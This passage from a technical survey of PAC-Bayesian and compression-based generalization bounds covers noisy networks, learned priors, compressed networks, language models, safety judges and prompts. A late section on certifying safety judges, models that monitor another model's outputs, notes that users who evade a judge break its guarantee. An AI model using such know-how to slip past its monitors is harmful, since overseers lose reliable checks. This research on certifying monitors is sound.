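Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, chose the posterior width by experiment. After training a network, they searched, one weight at a time, for the amount of noise that lowered training accuracy by a fixed target, holding the other weights fixed. Adding noise to all the weights at once can lower accuracy more, so they then rescaled all the variances by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy matched the target. Weights with little effect on accuracy got wide noise and therefore added little to the KL divergence.

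Langford and Caruana's networks had only two hidden units. With 100 training examples from a synthetic problem and 200 from the standard data set ADULT, the bounds were non-vacuous, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best available bound for a network without noise. They also varied the target loss of accuracy. More noise always lowered the complexity term, but the bound was lowest at a small loss of accuracy, close to the 1% and 5% they had used, and rose at larger losses. The noise reduced accuracy less on new data than on the training data. On ADULT, it lowered training accuracy by one percentage point and accuracy on new examples by about half a point.

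### Optimising the posterior directly

This search does not work for a large network, where changing any one weight usually has no measurable effect on the training error. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) adjusted all the means and widths together by gradient descent on the bound. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples.

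The experiments used a two-class version of MNIST, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. A network with one hidden layer of 600 units has 471,601 parameters, more than eight per image. The prior was a Gaussian centred at the random weights from which training started. Those weights do not depend on the data, so the prior is valid. At a prior width of 0.05, the starting value in the optimisation, centring the prior at zero instead would add more than 100,000 nats to the KL divergence for the initial weights alone.

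Dziugaite and Roy first trained the network with ordinary SGD for 20 passes through the data. They then minimised a square-root bound over the mean and width of every weight and over the prior's width. At each of the 200,000 steps, they drew one noisy copy of the network and used a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, because an error count has no useful gradient. They then rounded the prior's width to a value on a grid fixed in advance, which adds roughly a dozen nats. Finally, they drew 150,000 networks from Q to estimate R̂(Q), allowed for the sampling error, and inverted the kl form. The bounds hold with probability 0.965, which allows a failure probability of 0.025 for the training sample and 0.01 for the sampling of networks.

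They also trained a 600-unit network on labels chosen by coin flips.

| 600-unit network | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error without noise | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Test error without noise | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error with noise | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error with noise | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL in nats | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound | 0.161 | 1.352 (vacuous) |

On the true labels, the KL is 0.011 nats per weight. If no weight had moved and all had the same width, this KL would correspond to a posterior about 90% as wide as the prior. The kl form of the bound matters here too, since McAllester's square-root form would have given about 0.245 for the same network. The optimisation shifted the means, but SGD's original weights stayed well inside the region that Q covers. SGD had therefore found weights surrounded by a large region of others that perform nearly as well.

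### True labels and random labels

The KL separates these two networks, which the number of parameters and the training error cannot do. But the vacuous result is not surprising in itself, because any predictor errs half the time on random labels, and a valid bound could not have been much better than 0.5. (The value 1.352 is the complexity term alone, without the training error.)

The figure of 201,131 nats also overstates the contrast. Dziugaite and Roy used different optimisation settings for the random labels, and the search stopped far from the best bound. Leaving Q equal to P would have given a bound of about 0.5.

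By the kl inequality, any posterior that makes only 2.8% errors on 55,000 random binary labels has, with high probability, a KL of at least about 31,000 nats from any prior fixed in advance, whatever optimiser produced it. On the true labels, 5,144 nats were enough for the same training error. The region of good weights, measured by the prior, is therefore much larger for the true labels than it can be for random ones. This is direct evidence for the first part of the argument for wide posteriors, that a network which generalises can tolerate enough noise to make its bound non-vacuous. It does not show that this tolerance causes the good performance.

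Network size had a modest effect on the bound. A network with five times as many parameters, 2.4 million, had a KL of 8,558 nats and a bound of 0.223. All the bounds were far above the roughly 0.03 that a Chernoff bound on held-out images gives.

### Better training objectives

Later work tried to close this gap with better formulas for training. Rivasplata and colleagues (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, started from the inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), which leads to

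R(Q) ≤ ( √(R̂(Q) + c/2) + √(c/2) )²,

where c is the right side of the kl bound. This is tighter than the square-root form whenever it gives a value below 1/4. They reported a bound of 2.3% on the full ten-digit MNIST task with a prior centred at random weights. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, could not reproduce it, even after corresponding with Rivasplata's group. With the same architecture they got 30.3%.

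Two later results support the higher figure. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues obtained 31.6% for that architecture. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* obtained 31.5% in 2025 with improved objectives. With the values from the earlier comparison of bounds, one of these objectives, R̂ + c + √(2R̂c), gives 0.207, compared with 0.254 for the square-root form and 0.171 for the exact kl form. The paper also shows how to minimize the exact kl bound by gradient descent. All three of its objectives reached 31.5% after the weight on the KL term was tuned. The prior or the restriction to independent Gaussian noise therefore seems more likely to limit the bound now than the choice of training objective.

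Changing the architecture to a small convolutional network helped more. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used one to reduce the MNIST bound to 21.7%, with a KL of about 6,200 nats. The noisy network's test error was 5.1%. When they gave the KL less weight during training, this error fell to 1.5% but the bound rose to 36.5%. The wide posterior that kept the KL low also made the network less accurate, so minimising the bound produced a worse predictor.

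This conflict is more severe on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Lotfi and colleagues applied Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' method to it with a random prior and got a bound of 90%, the error rate of random guessing. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* reduced this to 73.8% with a network of only 9,946 parameters, whose noisy version misclassified up to 59% of the training images. Increasing the number of parameters to 315,722 raised the bound only to 75.8%, but for some deeper networks the optimisation left Q at the prior and learned nothing. The paper calls its CIFAR-10 bounds the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks. At best, this is true of noisy networks, because Lotfi and colleagues had published tighter bounds for compressed networks in 2022.

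### Priors trained on part of the data

A larger improvement came from centring the prior P at the weights of a network trained on the first m of the n training examples. The remaining n − m examples are independent of P, so they can give a valid bound. The posterior may still use all n examples. The KL is much smaller with this prior, but the bound divides it by n − m instead of n.

Dziugaite and colleagues proved that a prior based on part of the training data can give a tighter bound than Catoni's ideal prior, the average of Q over all possible training sets. In their example, a linear classifier learns from 100 examples with a step size that shrinks during training, so the noise in the first few examples has a large effect on the final weights. Those weights vary so much between training sets that the ideal prior gives a vacuous bound. A prior that depends on the first 24 examples accounts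 for most of this noise and lowers the bound to about 0.15.

A similar effect appears in real networks. Two runs of SGD usually end at quite different weights, but runs that start with the same examples in the same order end much closer together. On MNIST, fixing the posterior's mean at the weights SGD found and centring the prior at the result of a run on part of the data gave a bound of about 11%. Training to a lower error before stopping made the bound looser, because the later steps moved the weights in ways that the partial run did not predict.

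Optimising the posterior's mean as well makes the bounds tighter still. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues got a bound of about 23% for a network whose noisy version had a test error of about 20%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got bounds of 1.55% on MNIST, with a prior trained on half the data, and 16.7% on CIFAR-10, with a 15-layer network and a prior trained on 70% of the data.

These results are less informative about robustness to noise than the earlier ones. The KL depends on the posterior's width relative to the prior's, so when the prior's centre is already close to the trained weights, both distributions can be very narrow with almost no increase in the KL. Dziugaite and colleagues searched over prior widths as small as 0.0002. A network could have a tight bound of this kind even if noise of width 0.05 on its weights would ruin its accuracy.

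### How much does a learned prior explain?

In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the 16.7% bound, the KL was only about 5 nats. The network at the prior's centre had a test error of 14.9%, and the final noisy network had 14.75%, so almost all the learning had happened before the part of training that the bound covers.

Lotfi and colleagues object that when the KL is close to zero, the PAC-Bayesian bound is little more than a Hoeffding bound on a validation set. One can instead test the prior's central network on the held-out examples, without using a posterior. If it errs on the 15,000 held-out images as often as on the test set, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.01 gives an error bound of about 16.1%, slightly lower than the PAC-Bayesian one. Lotfi and colleagues found this method competitive with or better than several published bounds, and concluded that a PAC-Bayesian bound with a learned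 prior explains only the step from prior to posterior. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* leaves out learned priors for the same reason.

Dziugaite and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection in 2020. A held-out test evaluates a network trained without the held-out data, whereas their posterior depends on the entire training set. They argue that a held-out bound "simply reports that generalization has occurred", while the KL from a learned prior measures how predictable SGD's final weights are from part of the data. That predictability is a form of stability, which may explain good performance on new data.

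The answer is convincing for their 11% bound on MNIST, where the posterior stays at SGD's weights and the KL divergence measures something about SGD. It is much weaker for the tightest bounds, where the optimiser selected a posterior a few nats from the prior. Even for the 11% bound, the answer doesn't explain the first part of training.

*Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) tries to include that first part. Let P₁ be a prior learned from early data, and write

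R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γR(P₁) ] + γR(P₁).

The bracketed term has a PAC-Bayesian bound with P₁ as the prior, computed on data not used to learn P₁. The last term has a separate bound, with P₁ as the posterior and a random prior fixed in advance. A posterior may depend on the data, so this second bound can use all n examples. The procedure can split R(P₁) again in the same way. With γ = 1/2 and eight stages, which added between 469 and 30,000 examples each, the MNIST bound was 15.8%, compared with 45.7% for a random prior and 40.8% for an ordinary learned prior in the same experiments.

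The KLs of the eight stages add up to roughly 3,700 nats, so the method accounts for learning from the beginning. But each stage halves the contribution of all earlier stages. The second stage has the largest KL, about 1,800 nats, but contributes less than 0.002 to the final bound of 0.158. The last three stages contribute about 0.13, though their KLs total only around 100 nats. Lotfi and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to most of the bound.

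### The tightest bounds so far

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) has the lowest CIFAR-10 error bound for a noisy network, 14.0%. The KL divergence between its posterior and prior was only 1.6 nats. Random networks practically never classify 86% of these images correctly, so with a KL that small, the prior must already have been about as accurate as the posterior.

| Data set | Centre of the prior | Bound | KL in nats | Source |
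|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class MNIST | Random | 16.1% | 5,144 | Dziugaite and Roy |
| MNIST | Random | 21.7% | about 6,200 | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues |
| MNIST | Learned | 1.55% | about 3 | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues |
| MNIST | Learned | 2.28% | 4.7 | Bazinet and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 73.8% | about 2,600 | *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* |
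| CIFAR-10 | Learned | 16.7% | about 5 | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Learned | 14.0% | 1.6 | Bazinet and colleagues |

Only the bounds with random priors test whether a wide posterior can certify learning from scratch. On MNIST it can, though the bounds are loose. On CIFAR-10, the evidence so far indicates that the noise needed to keep the KL low destroys most of what the network has learned.

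*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) uses distributions over data instead of weights and reports bounds of 8.8% to 10.3% on MNIST for networks with up to 4.2 million parameters. The results of Dziugaite and Roy and of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues contradict the paper's claim that bounds based on weights become vacuous above 100,000 parameters, even with learned priors. A bound that does not depend on the network's complexity needs some other condition to rule out networks that have memorised random labels.

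### The noisy network and the network in use

All the bounds in the table apply to the Gibbs predictor. One can instead use the mean weights or let many noisy copies of the network vote, and both were more accurate for the convolutional network with the 21.7% bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured test errors of 5.1% for the Gibbs predictor, 2.6% for the mean weights and 2.6% for a vote among 100 noisy copies.

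A vote over all of Q has a weaker guarantee. Its risk is at most 2R(Q), because whenever it gets an example wrong, at least half of the probability in Q must be on networks that also get it wrong. The network with the mean weights has no such guarantee. With learned priors, the three predictors usually differ less. For the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with the 16.7% bound, their test errors were within 0.1 percentage points of one another, though for one 9-layer network the gap was about two points. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the errors are close because training found a large region of good solutions, but noise that is narrow to begin with would have the same effect.

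Bazinet and colleagues bound the risk of an ordinary network by comparing it with a noisy one. Whenever the ordinary network errs, either the noisy network errs too or the two disagree. The ordinary network's risk is therefore at most the noisy network's risk, R(Q), plus the rate of disagreement, which one can estimate from new unlabeled examples. This works however the ordinary network was trained, but adding the disagreement raises the bound from 2.28% to 4.83% on MNIST and from 14.0% to 28.1% on CIFAR-10.

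## Computed bounds for compressed networks and language models

For noisy networks with a random prior, the lowest CIFAR-10 bound so far is 73.8%. Lotfi and colleagues had already reached 58.2% in 2022, with a posterior that puts all its probability on one compressed network. Their result is consistent with the argument for wide posteriors, even though no posterior is more concentrated than theirs, because compressing a network means rounding its weights, and rounding is a perturbation that the network has to tolerate.

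### Rounding and posterior width

Rounding each weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing g moves it by at most g/2, and typically by about g/√12 (the root-mean-square error if weights are spread evenly between grid points). If errors of this size ruin the network, it needs a finer grid and therefore more bits per weight.

In the complexity term, a rounded weight is equivalent to a noisy one spread over its rounding interval. A Gaussian prior of width s defines a discrete prior on the rounding grid, where each grid point gets the total probability p of the weights that round to it. Under this discrete prior, a point mass on one grid point has a KL of ln(1/p). A posterior that covers the whole rounding interval, in proportion to the Gaussian prior, has the same KL under the Gaussian prior.

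The table gives the KL divergence for one weight when s = 1 and the weight is at the prior's centre. The noisy weight has a Gaussian posterior whose width σ equals the typical rounding error.

| Grid spacing g | KL of the rounded weight | Matching width σ | KL of the noisy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.22 | 0.029 | 3.05 |
| 0.2 | 2.53 | 0.058 | 2.35 |
| 0.4 | 1.84 | 0.115 | 1.67 |

Doubling the spacing shortens the description of each weight by one bit, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Doubling σ gives the same reduction as long as σ is much smaller than s. For the same typical error, rounding requires 0.18 nats more per weight than Gaussian noise.

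Compressed networks can still have tighter bounds, because rounding only has to produce one accurate network, whereas random noise has to be harmless on average. A compression algorithm can choose among nearby grid points and adjust the other weights to compensate for rounding errors, so a network can stay accurate after coarse rounding even if random noise of the same size would make it less accurate. The bound also applies directly to the fixed, compressed network, without derandomisation.

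Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument linking flat minima to short descriptions requires the minimum to be equally flat for each parameter, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) recalls. If all weights share one grid, the most sensitive ones determine its spacing.

### Adding noise to a compressed network

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, measured how much robustness can further tighten the bound for a network that has already been compressed. They set most of the network's weights to zero and rounded the rest to a short list of values. The compressed file holds the list, the positions of the remaining weights and which value each one takes. The file's length alone gives an Occam bound.

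They then added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights and used a prior made of overlapping Gaussians, one centred on each value in the list. If the noise is about as wide as the gap between neighbouring values, a noisy weight could have come from any of several values, so the bits that distinguish those values no longer count in full toward the bound.

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed size | 8.1 KiB | 452 KiB |
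| Saving from noise | 1.88 KiB | 102 KiB |
| Effective size | 6.23 KiB | 350 KiB |
| Bound on the error rate | 46% | 96.5% |

The noise reduced the effective size of both networks by about 23% and hardly changed their accuracy. The MNIST network kept 1.5% of its 431,000 weights at 4 bits each. The noise saved about 2.4 bits per remaining weight, so the compressed weights still had far more precision than the network needed.

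The ImageNet bound was the first non-vacuous one for that task, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Zhou and colleagues used Catoni's form of the inequality, which gives a bound that never exceeds 1. The square-root form would have given a value above 1, because the effective size amounts to about 1.7 nats per image and the noisy network misclassified 35% of the training images.

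### Training in a random subspace

Lotfi and colleagues shortened the description much further by restricting the network before training it. Let θ₀ be the random initial weights, a list of D numbers. They write the trained weights as

θ = θ₀ + Aw,

where A is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of only d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate θ₀ and A, so the description only has to contain w.

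They then round w to a small number of levels and train the levels together with w. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they ignore the rounding step when computing gradients. Arithmetic coding, which gives common levels shorter codes, compresses the rounded numbers to about the entropy of the levels. With d = 1,000 and seven levels whose entropy is 2.5 bits, the rounded numbers take 2,500 bits, and the list of levels and their frequencies takes about 180 more.

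The prior gives each network h a probability proportional to 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h. K(h) is uncomputable, but any file from which h can be reconstructed gives an upper bound on it. If the file is l bits long, ln(1/P(h)) is at most l ln 2 + 2 ln l, where the 2 ln l term accounts for encoding where the file ends. The file must also record any settings chosen after seeing the data, such as d and the number of levels, which adds a few bits.

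The table compares the resulting bounds with those of Zhou and colleagues, with a version of the new method that prunes weights instead of using a subspace, and with noisy networks. None of these bounds uses a data-dependent prior.

| Data set | Zhou and colleagues | Pruning | Random subspace | Noisy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 47.9% | 11.6% | 21.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.6% | 54.9% | 32.8% | 46.5% |
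| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 58.2% | 73.8% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | – | 93.5% | – |

Most of the improvement comes from the subspace. On MNIST it reduced the description to about 3,100 bits (2,200 nats), compared with 6.5 KB for pruning and roughly 6,200 nats for the noisy network. On CIFAR-10 the compressed network takes 1.2 KB. Its bound implies that it misclassified roughly a third of the training images, whereas the noisy CIFAR-10 network with the 73.8% bound misclassified more than half.

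On ImageNet, such compression can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that an effective size of 30 KiB would give a sharp bound if the network kept a training accuracy of 90%. Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network to 46.3 KB, but their error bound of about 94% at that size implies a training error of roughly 70%.

If a network trains well in a random subspace, that is evidence that many weight settings work. In three dimensions, a random line can cross a surface but almost never hits a given curve. In the same way, a random subspace of d dimensions can be expected to meet the set of good weights only if that set extends in roughly D − d dimensions or more. A network that trains well with d = 1,000 therefore has good settings that extend in all but about 1,000 dimensions. Although the posterior is a single point, this method finds that point only because the good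 region is large.

### Shuffled pixels and shuffled labels

Lotfi and colleagues used their bounds to test whether compressibility depends on the structure in the data. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, each with 500,000 parameters. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and the other was fully connected.

On the original images, the convolutional network was more compressible than the fully connected network and had the better bound. Shuffling the pixels destroys the local patterns that filters detect. It made the convolutional network much less compressible, and its bound became worse than that of the fully connected network, which the shuffling did not affect. This matches how the two kinds of network perform on new data. Shuffling the labels instead made every bound 100%, whatever the dimension of the subspace.

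The last result follows from a counting argument. Fewer than 2^(m−c+1) programs are at most m − c bits long, so at most a fraction 2^(−c+1) of m-bit strings can be compressed by c bits or more. A network and a list of corrections to its predictions together encode the labels, so for random labels they must take about as many bits as the labels themselves. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labels in ten classes, or about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised random labels needs about 20 KB. With no training errors, the kl form then gives a bound of 90%, which is the error rate of guessing.

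They also compared SGD with training on the full data set at every step, which removes the noise from random batches. The MNIST bounds were 11.55% with SGD and 11.20% without it, and the CIFAR-10 bounds for a ResNet-18 were 74.7% and 75.3%. Even if SGD noise leads to flatter minima, that effect was not needed to get these bounds.

The bounds were tighter for networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks usually do better on new data. Lotfi and colleagues thought a better compression method might reverse this trend in the bounds. They did not claim that a network must be compressible to generalise.

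### Bounds for language models

Each token in training text depends on the ones before it, which violates the assumption that examples are independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) counted whole documents as examples and trained in a random subspace of a low-rank update to the weights. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. But a corpus has far fewer documents than tokens, and Finzi and colleagues point out that the necessary compression, more than a hundredfold, severely degrades the model.

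*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) bounds a different quantity, the *token-wise risk*. This is the model's expected log loss when the next token is redrawn from the true distribution and its context in the training text stays fixed, averaged over all positions. Because every token counts as a data point, much milder compression is enough for a non-vacuous bound, and the method gave such bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. The guarantee is narrower, though, because it covers only new tokens that follow contexts from the training text, not new documents.

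The 2024 proof used Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to dependent sequences. Finzi and colleagues replaced it with a Freedman-style inequality that also accounts for how much the loss varies. Let ℓₖ be the loss on token k and μₖ its expected value given the context. Because μₖ depends on the unknown true distribution, the proof uses a substitute yₖ, the loss the model would expect if its own predicted distribution were correct. Computing yₖ doesn't require seeing the token. Let Δ be an upper limit on ℓₖ − yₖ, and let Aₖ = (yₖ − ℓₖ)/Δ.

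As in the betting proofs, take a gambler whose wealth changes by a factor 1 + sAₖ at each token, for some s between 0 and 1. Since 1 + x is at most eˣ, the expected factor is at most exp(s(yₖ − μₖ)/Δ). Dividing each factor by this limit gives a process whose expected value never rises above 1, so Markov's inequality applies as before. After rearranging, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average of (μₖ − ℓₖ) ≤ (Δ/s) · [ ln(1/δ)/n + average of v(sAₖ) ],

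where n is the number of tokens and v(x) = x − ln(1 + x). For small x, v(x) is about x²/2, so the last term measures the spread of the losses around the model's own expectations. To cover every model and a grid of values of s, replace ln(1/δ)/n by

C = (L(h) + ln(|S|/δ))/n,

where L(h) is the model's description length in nats and |S| is the number of grid points.

If the losses vary little, s can be close to 1 and the gap is about ΔC. Azuma's inequality gives Δ√(C/2) however much the losses vary. At C = 1/9, the two values are about 0.11Δ and 0.24Δ.

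### Why the bound tightens with scale

If we round each of a model's N parameters to b bits, C is (N/n)·b·ln 2, apart from a negligible term. With prediction smoothing to limit the loss, the bound on the rounded model's token-wise risk is the original model's training loss plus four terms. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens.

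| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C · ln V | 1.22 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap, the extra training loss from rounding | 0.10 |
| Loss variation × √C | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The training loss in such a case is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound is far from vacuous. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 45 tokens.

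Removing one bit per parameter lowers C by 0.035 and the largest term by 0.37 nats. The bound tightens if the quantisation gap grows by less than the total reduction. Choosing a posterior width involves the same tradeoff.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 4 bits per parameter. They left out the largest model because it did not quantise properly. They chose checkpoints where the split between model size and data was close to the best for the computing budget, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The loss variation, quantisation gap and training loss all fell as the models grew, so the bound tightened. But C ln V and the smoothing term make up most of the gap, and they do not shrink at a fixed 4 bits.

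Those terms shrink only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. The first is that flatter minima allow coarser rounding. In the quadratic approximation, rounding parameters to a grid with spacing g raises the loss by about g²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. With a more careful rounding method, the error falls with model size if the Hessian's eigenvalues decay quickly and none is negative. Finzi and colleagues found fast decay in trained models but also some negative eigenvalues, and the version of the method that the argument assumes is too slow to run.

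The second reason comes from the loss curve. A sender and a receiver can start from the same untrained model, encode each batch of data with the current model, and then both train on it. The total message length is the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the length of the same data encoded with the final model gives an estimate of how much information the model has learned. For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the description length per token should fall with scale. At the sizes tested, counting 4 bits per parameter still gave the tighter bound.

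### Shorter codes for the same behaviour

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that PAC-Bayesian theory leaves open how to quantify a network's description length. A loose bound may therefore mean only that nobody has found a good enough code. The estimate from the loss curve is small for large models, but it comes from subtracting two message lengths, which does not produce a file from which anyone could rebuild the model.

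*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a valid code with a similar property. A student model trains on batches of text that it generates itself, and a stronger teacher model selects which batches to use. Sender and receiver share the random seed, so both can generate the same candidate batches. The receiver therefore needs only the index of each chosen batch to repeat the student's training exactly. The selection rule makes the chosen batch follow the teacher's distribution, and the index takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits per step, which is close to zero when the two models already agree.

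Running the encoder would be impractical because it draws about 2^KL candidates at each step. A bound needs only the length of the code, which Qiu and colleagues compute by sampling directly from the teacher. For language models trained with the best split between model size and data, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. In the formula of Finzi and colleagues, going from 4 bits to 1 would reduce the sum of C ln V and the smoothing term from 2.0 to 0.6 nats. The bounds of Qiu and colleagues for billion-parameter models are the tightest so far. They are tighter than bounds based on 4-bit rounding, even if rounding is assumed to cause no error, and they tighten with scale. At equal loss, larger models also had shorter codes, the opposite of what Lotfi and colleagues found in 2022.

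As with "bits back", the description is shorter because it doesn't matter which sample the receiver gets. But the tolerance here is to changes in the training data rather than noise on the weights, so a network can have a short description for reasons other than flatness.

Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, bring the spread over weights back into bounds for a single network. Like Honavar and colleagues, they group weight settings that behave identically, here meaning that they have the same loss on every input. The description length then depends on the group's total prior probability. If a uniform prior covers 2^B settings and N of them behave identically, the description length falls from B bits to B − log₂ N.

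Eamaz and Soltanalian tested this exhaustively on 3 × 3 weight matrices, pooling two levels of precision for the network's internal activations. With weights of −1 or +1, one behaviour took 8.4 bits to describe instead of 10, because three settings produced it. With a third weight value allowed, ten settings shared a behaviour, and its description shrank from 15.3 bits to 11.9. A full language model has too many settings to enumerate, so they find groups of settings that agree on the training data, then test whether those settings still agree on new inputs. The possible disagreement adds a term to the bound, so the method helps only when the group is large enough to outweigh that term. For some complete models, the group was large enough, and the bounds were tighter than those from lossless compression.

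### Certifying safety judges

A fine-tuned model can have a much shorter description than one trained from scratch, because the file only has to record the changes to an existing model. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply this to judges, which are language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They adapted each of five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four data sets of labelled examples.

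The usual method, LoRA, adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each frozen weight matrix. Its descriptions took 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest data set (300,567 examples), and its bounds were vacuous in every case. A much smaller variant, TinyLoRA, fixes almost everything in the update in advance and can train as few as one number per layer. For a model with 32 layers and 2 bits per number, the trained values take 64 bits. Each layer also needs a 16-bit scale to convert the rounded values back, which adds 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues use a single scale for all layers, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

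This saving matters most when there is little training data. With their formula, 576 bits contribute 410 nats to the KL and 80 bits contribute 63. If the judge misclassified 10% of the training examples, the shared scale would lower the bound from about 59% to 27% on the smallest data set, which has 792 examples. With 300,567 examples, the bound would exceed the training error by only about two percentage points at 576 bits and one at 80 bits.

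Lamb and colleagues computed bounds for five models, four data sets and two losses (the 0–1 loss and a squared error on the predicted probabilities). The method with the shared scale had the tightest bound in all 40 combinations. On the largest data set, its bounds on the error rate were between 0.169 and 0.226, and its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. Most of that increase came from training so few numbers, not from rounding them.

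On average, 2-bit precision gave the tightest bounds on the two smaller data sets and 4-bit precision on the two larger ones. Similarly, in the formula for the best Gaussian width, λ grows with more data and the best posterior becomes narrower.

A held-out test would probably still give a tighter bound. If a judge made errors on 10% of 396 held-out examples, half of the 792 available, its true error rate would be bounded at about 14%, compared with 27% for the 80-bit code at the same confidence. The compression bound would be tighter only if training on half the examples made the judge much worse, which seems unlikely when training fits only 32 numbers. Lamb and colleagues reply that held-out tests use up scarce labels and reveal little about why a judge generalises, and the second point is the better reason to prefer their bounds.

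### Reinforcement learning and prompts

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend the method to models trained by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. This is difficult because such a model samples its answers at random from a distribution that training changes. They use a standard trick to separate the randomness from the model. They add independent noise from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to the model's score for each token, then pick the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's sampling exactly and makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, so the Occam bound applies as usual.

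Since the bound allows any training procedure, Zhu and colleagues trained a large LoRA teacher, trained a TinyLoRA student to imitate it, and rounded the student's parameters to five levels. Only the student's description enters the bound. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, with descriptions almost 15,000 times shorter on average. Without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

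The experiments tested a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million training problems in each. The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9–51% and fell 6–11% short of the student's own. About two percentage points of this shortfall come from estimating the training accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems, so more computation alone would tighten the bounds.

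A prompt is an even shorter description. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, leave the model unchanged and search for the instruction that makes it classify hate speech most accurately. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt, either alone or after a sentence describing the task. The table shows three prompts they found, with bounds recalculated for the same number of examples.

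| Prompt | KL in nats | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?", prior with task description | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 0.468 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?", prior without description | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 0.734 |
| A long definition, optimised for accuracy only | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 0.953 |

The long prompt has the lowest training error but not the lowest test error. This only suggests overfitting, because the differences in test error are within the margin of uncertainty. The best bound is four times the test error, but any non-vacuous bound from 150 to 300 examples is unusual. Madras and colleagues used the explicit formula of Tolstikhin and Seldin, and inverting the kl form instead would tighten their bounds.

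They also point out that a uniform posterior over k good prompts lowers the KL by ln k. Ten equally probable paraphrases that work equally well would lower it by 2.3 nats. Their experiments used k = 1, so they did not test this benefit of a wider posterior.

### Conditions on the guarantees

These bounds apply only to the compressed model. If a company certifies an 80-bit adaptor and then deploys the more accurate LoRA version, the guarantee does not cover the deployed model. Adding the rate at which the two models disagree to the bound would extend it to the deployed model, but when Bazinet and colleagues did this for noisy networks, their bounds doubled.

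The data must also come from the same distribution as in deployment. For a safety judge, that distribution depends on the model it monitors. Lamb and colleagues state that a change to that model, its system prompt, its sampling settings or the mix of user prompts requires a new calculation. Users who learn to evade the judge also change the distribution. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for a different distribution, but it needs labelled examples from that distribution. If those examples played no part in choosing the model, the bound no longer includes the description length and becomes an ordinary held-out test.

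The bounds for fine-tuned models and prompts take the pretrained model as given. An 80-bit description is enough because the receiver already has a judge with billions of parameters, and the bound does not explain how that judge learned to recognise unsafe text. The same objection applies to data-dependent priors. The guarantee also requires the pretrained model to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. Many of these examples come from public data sets, which may have been in the pretraining text. If they were, the prior depends on the data and the proof no longer applies.

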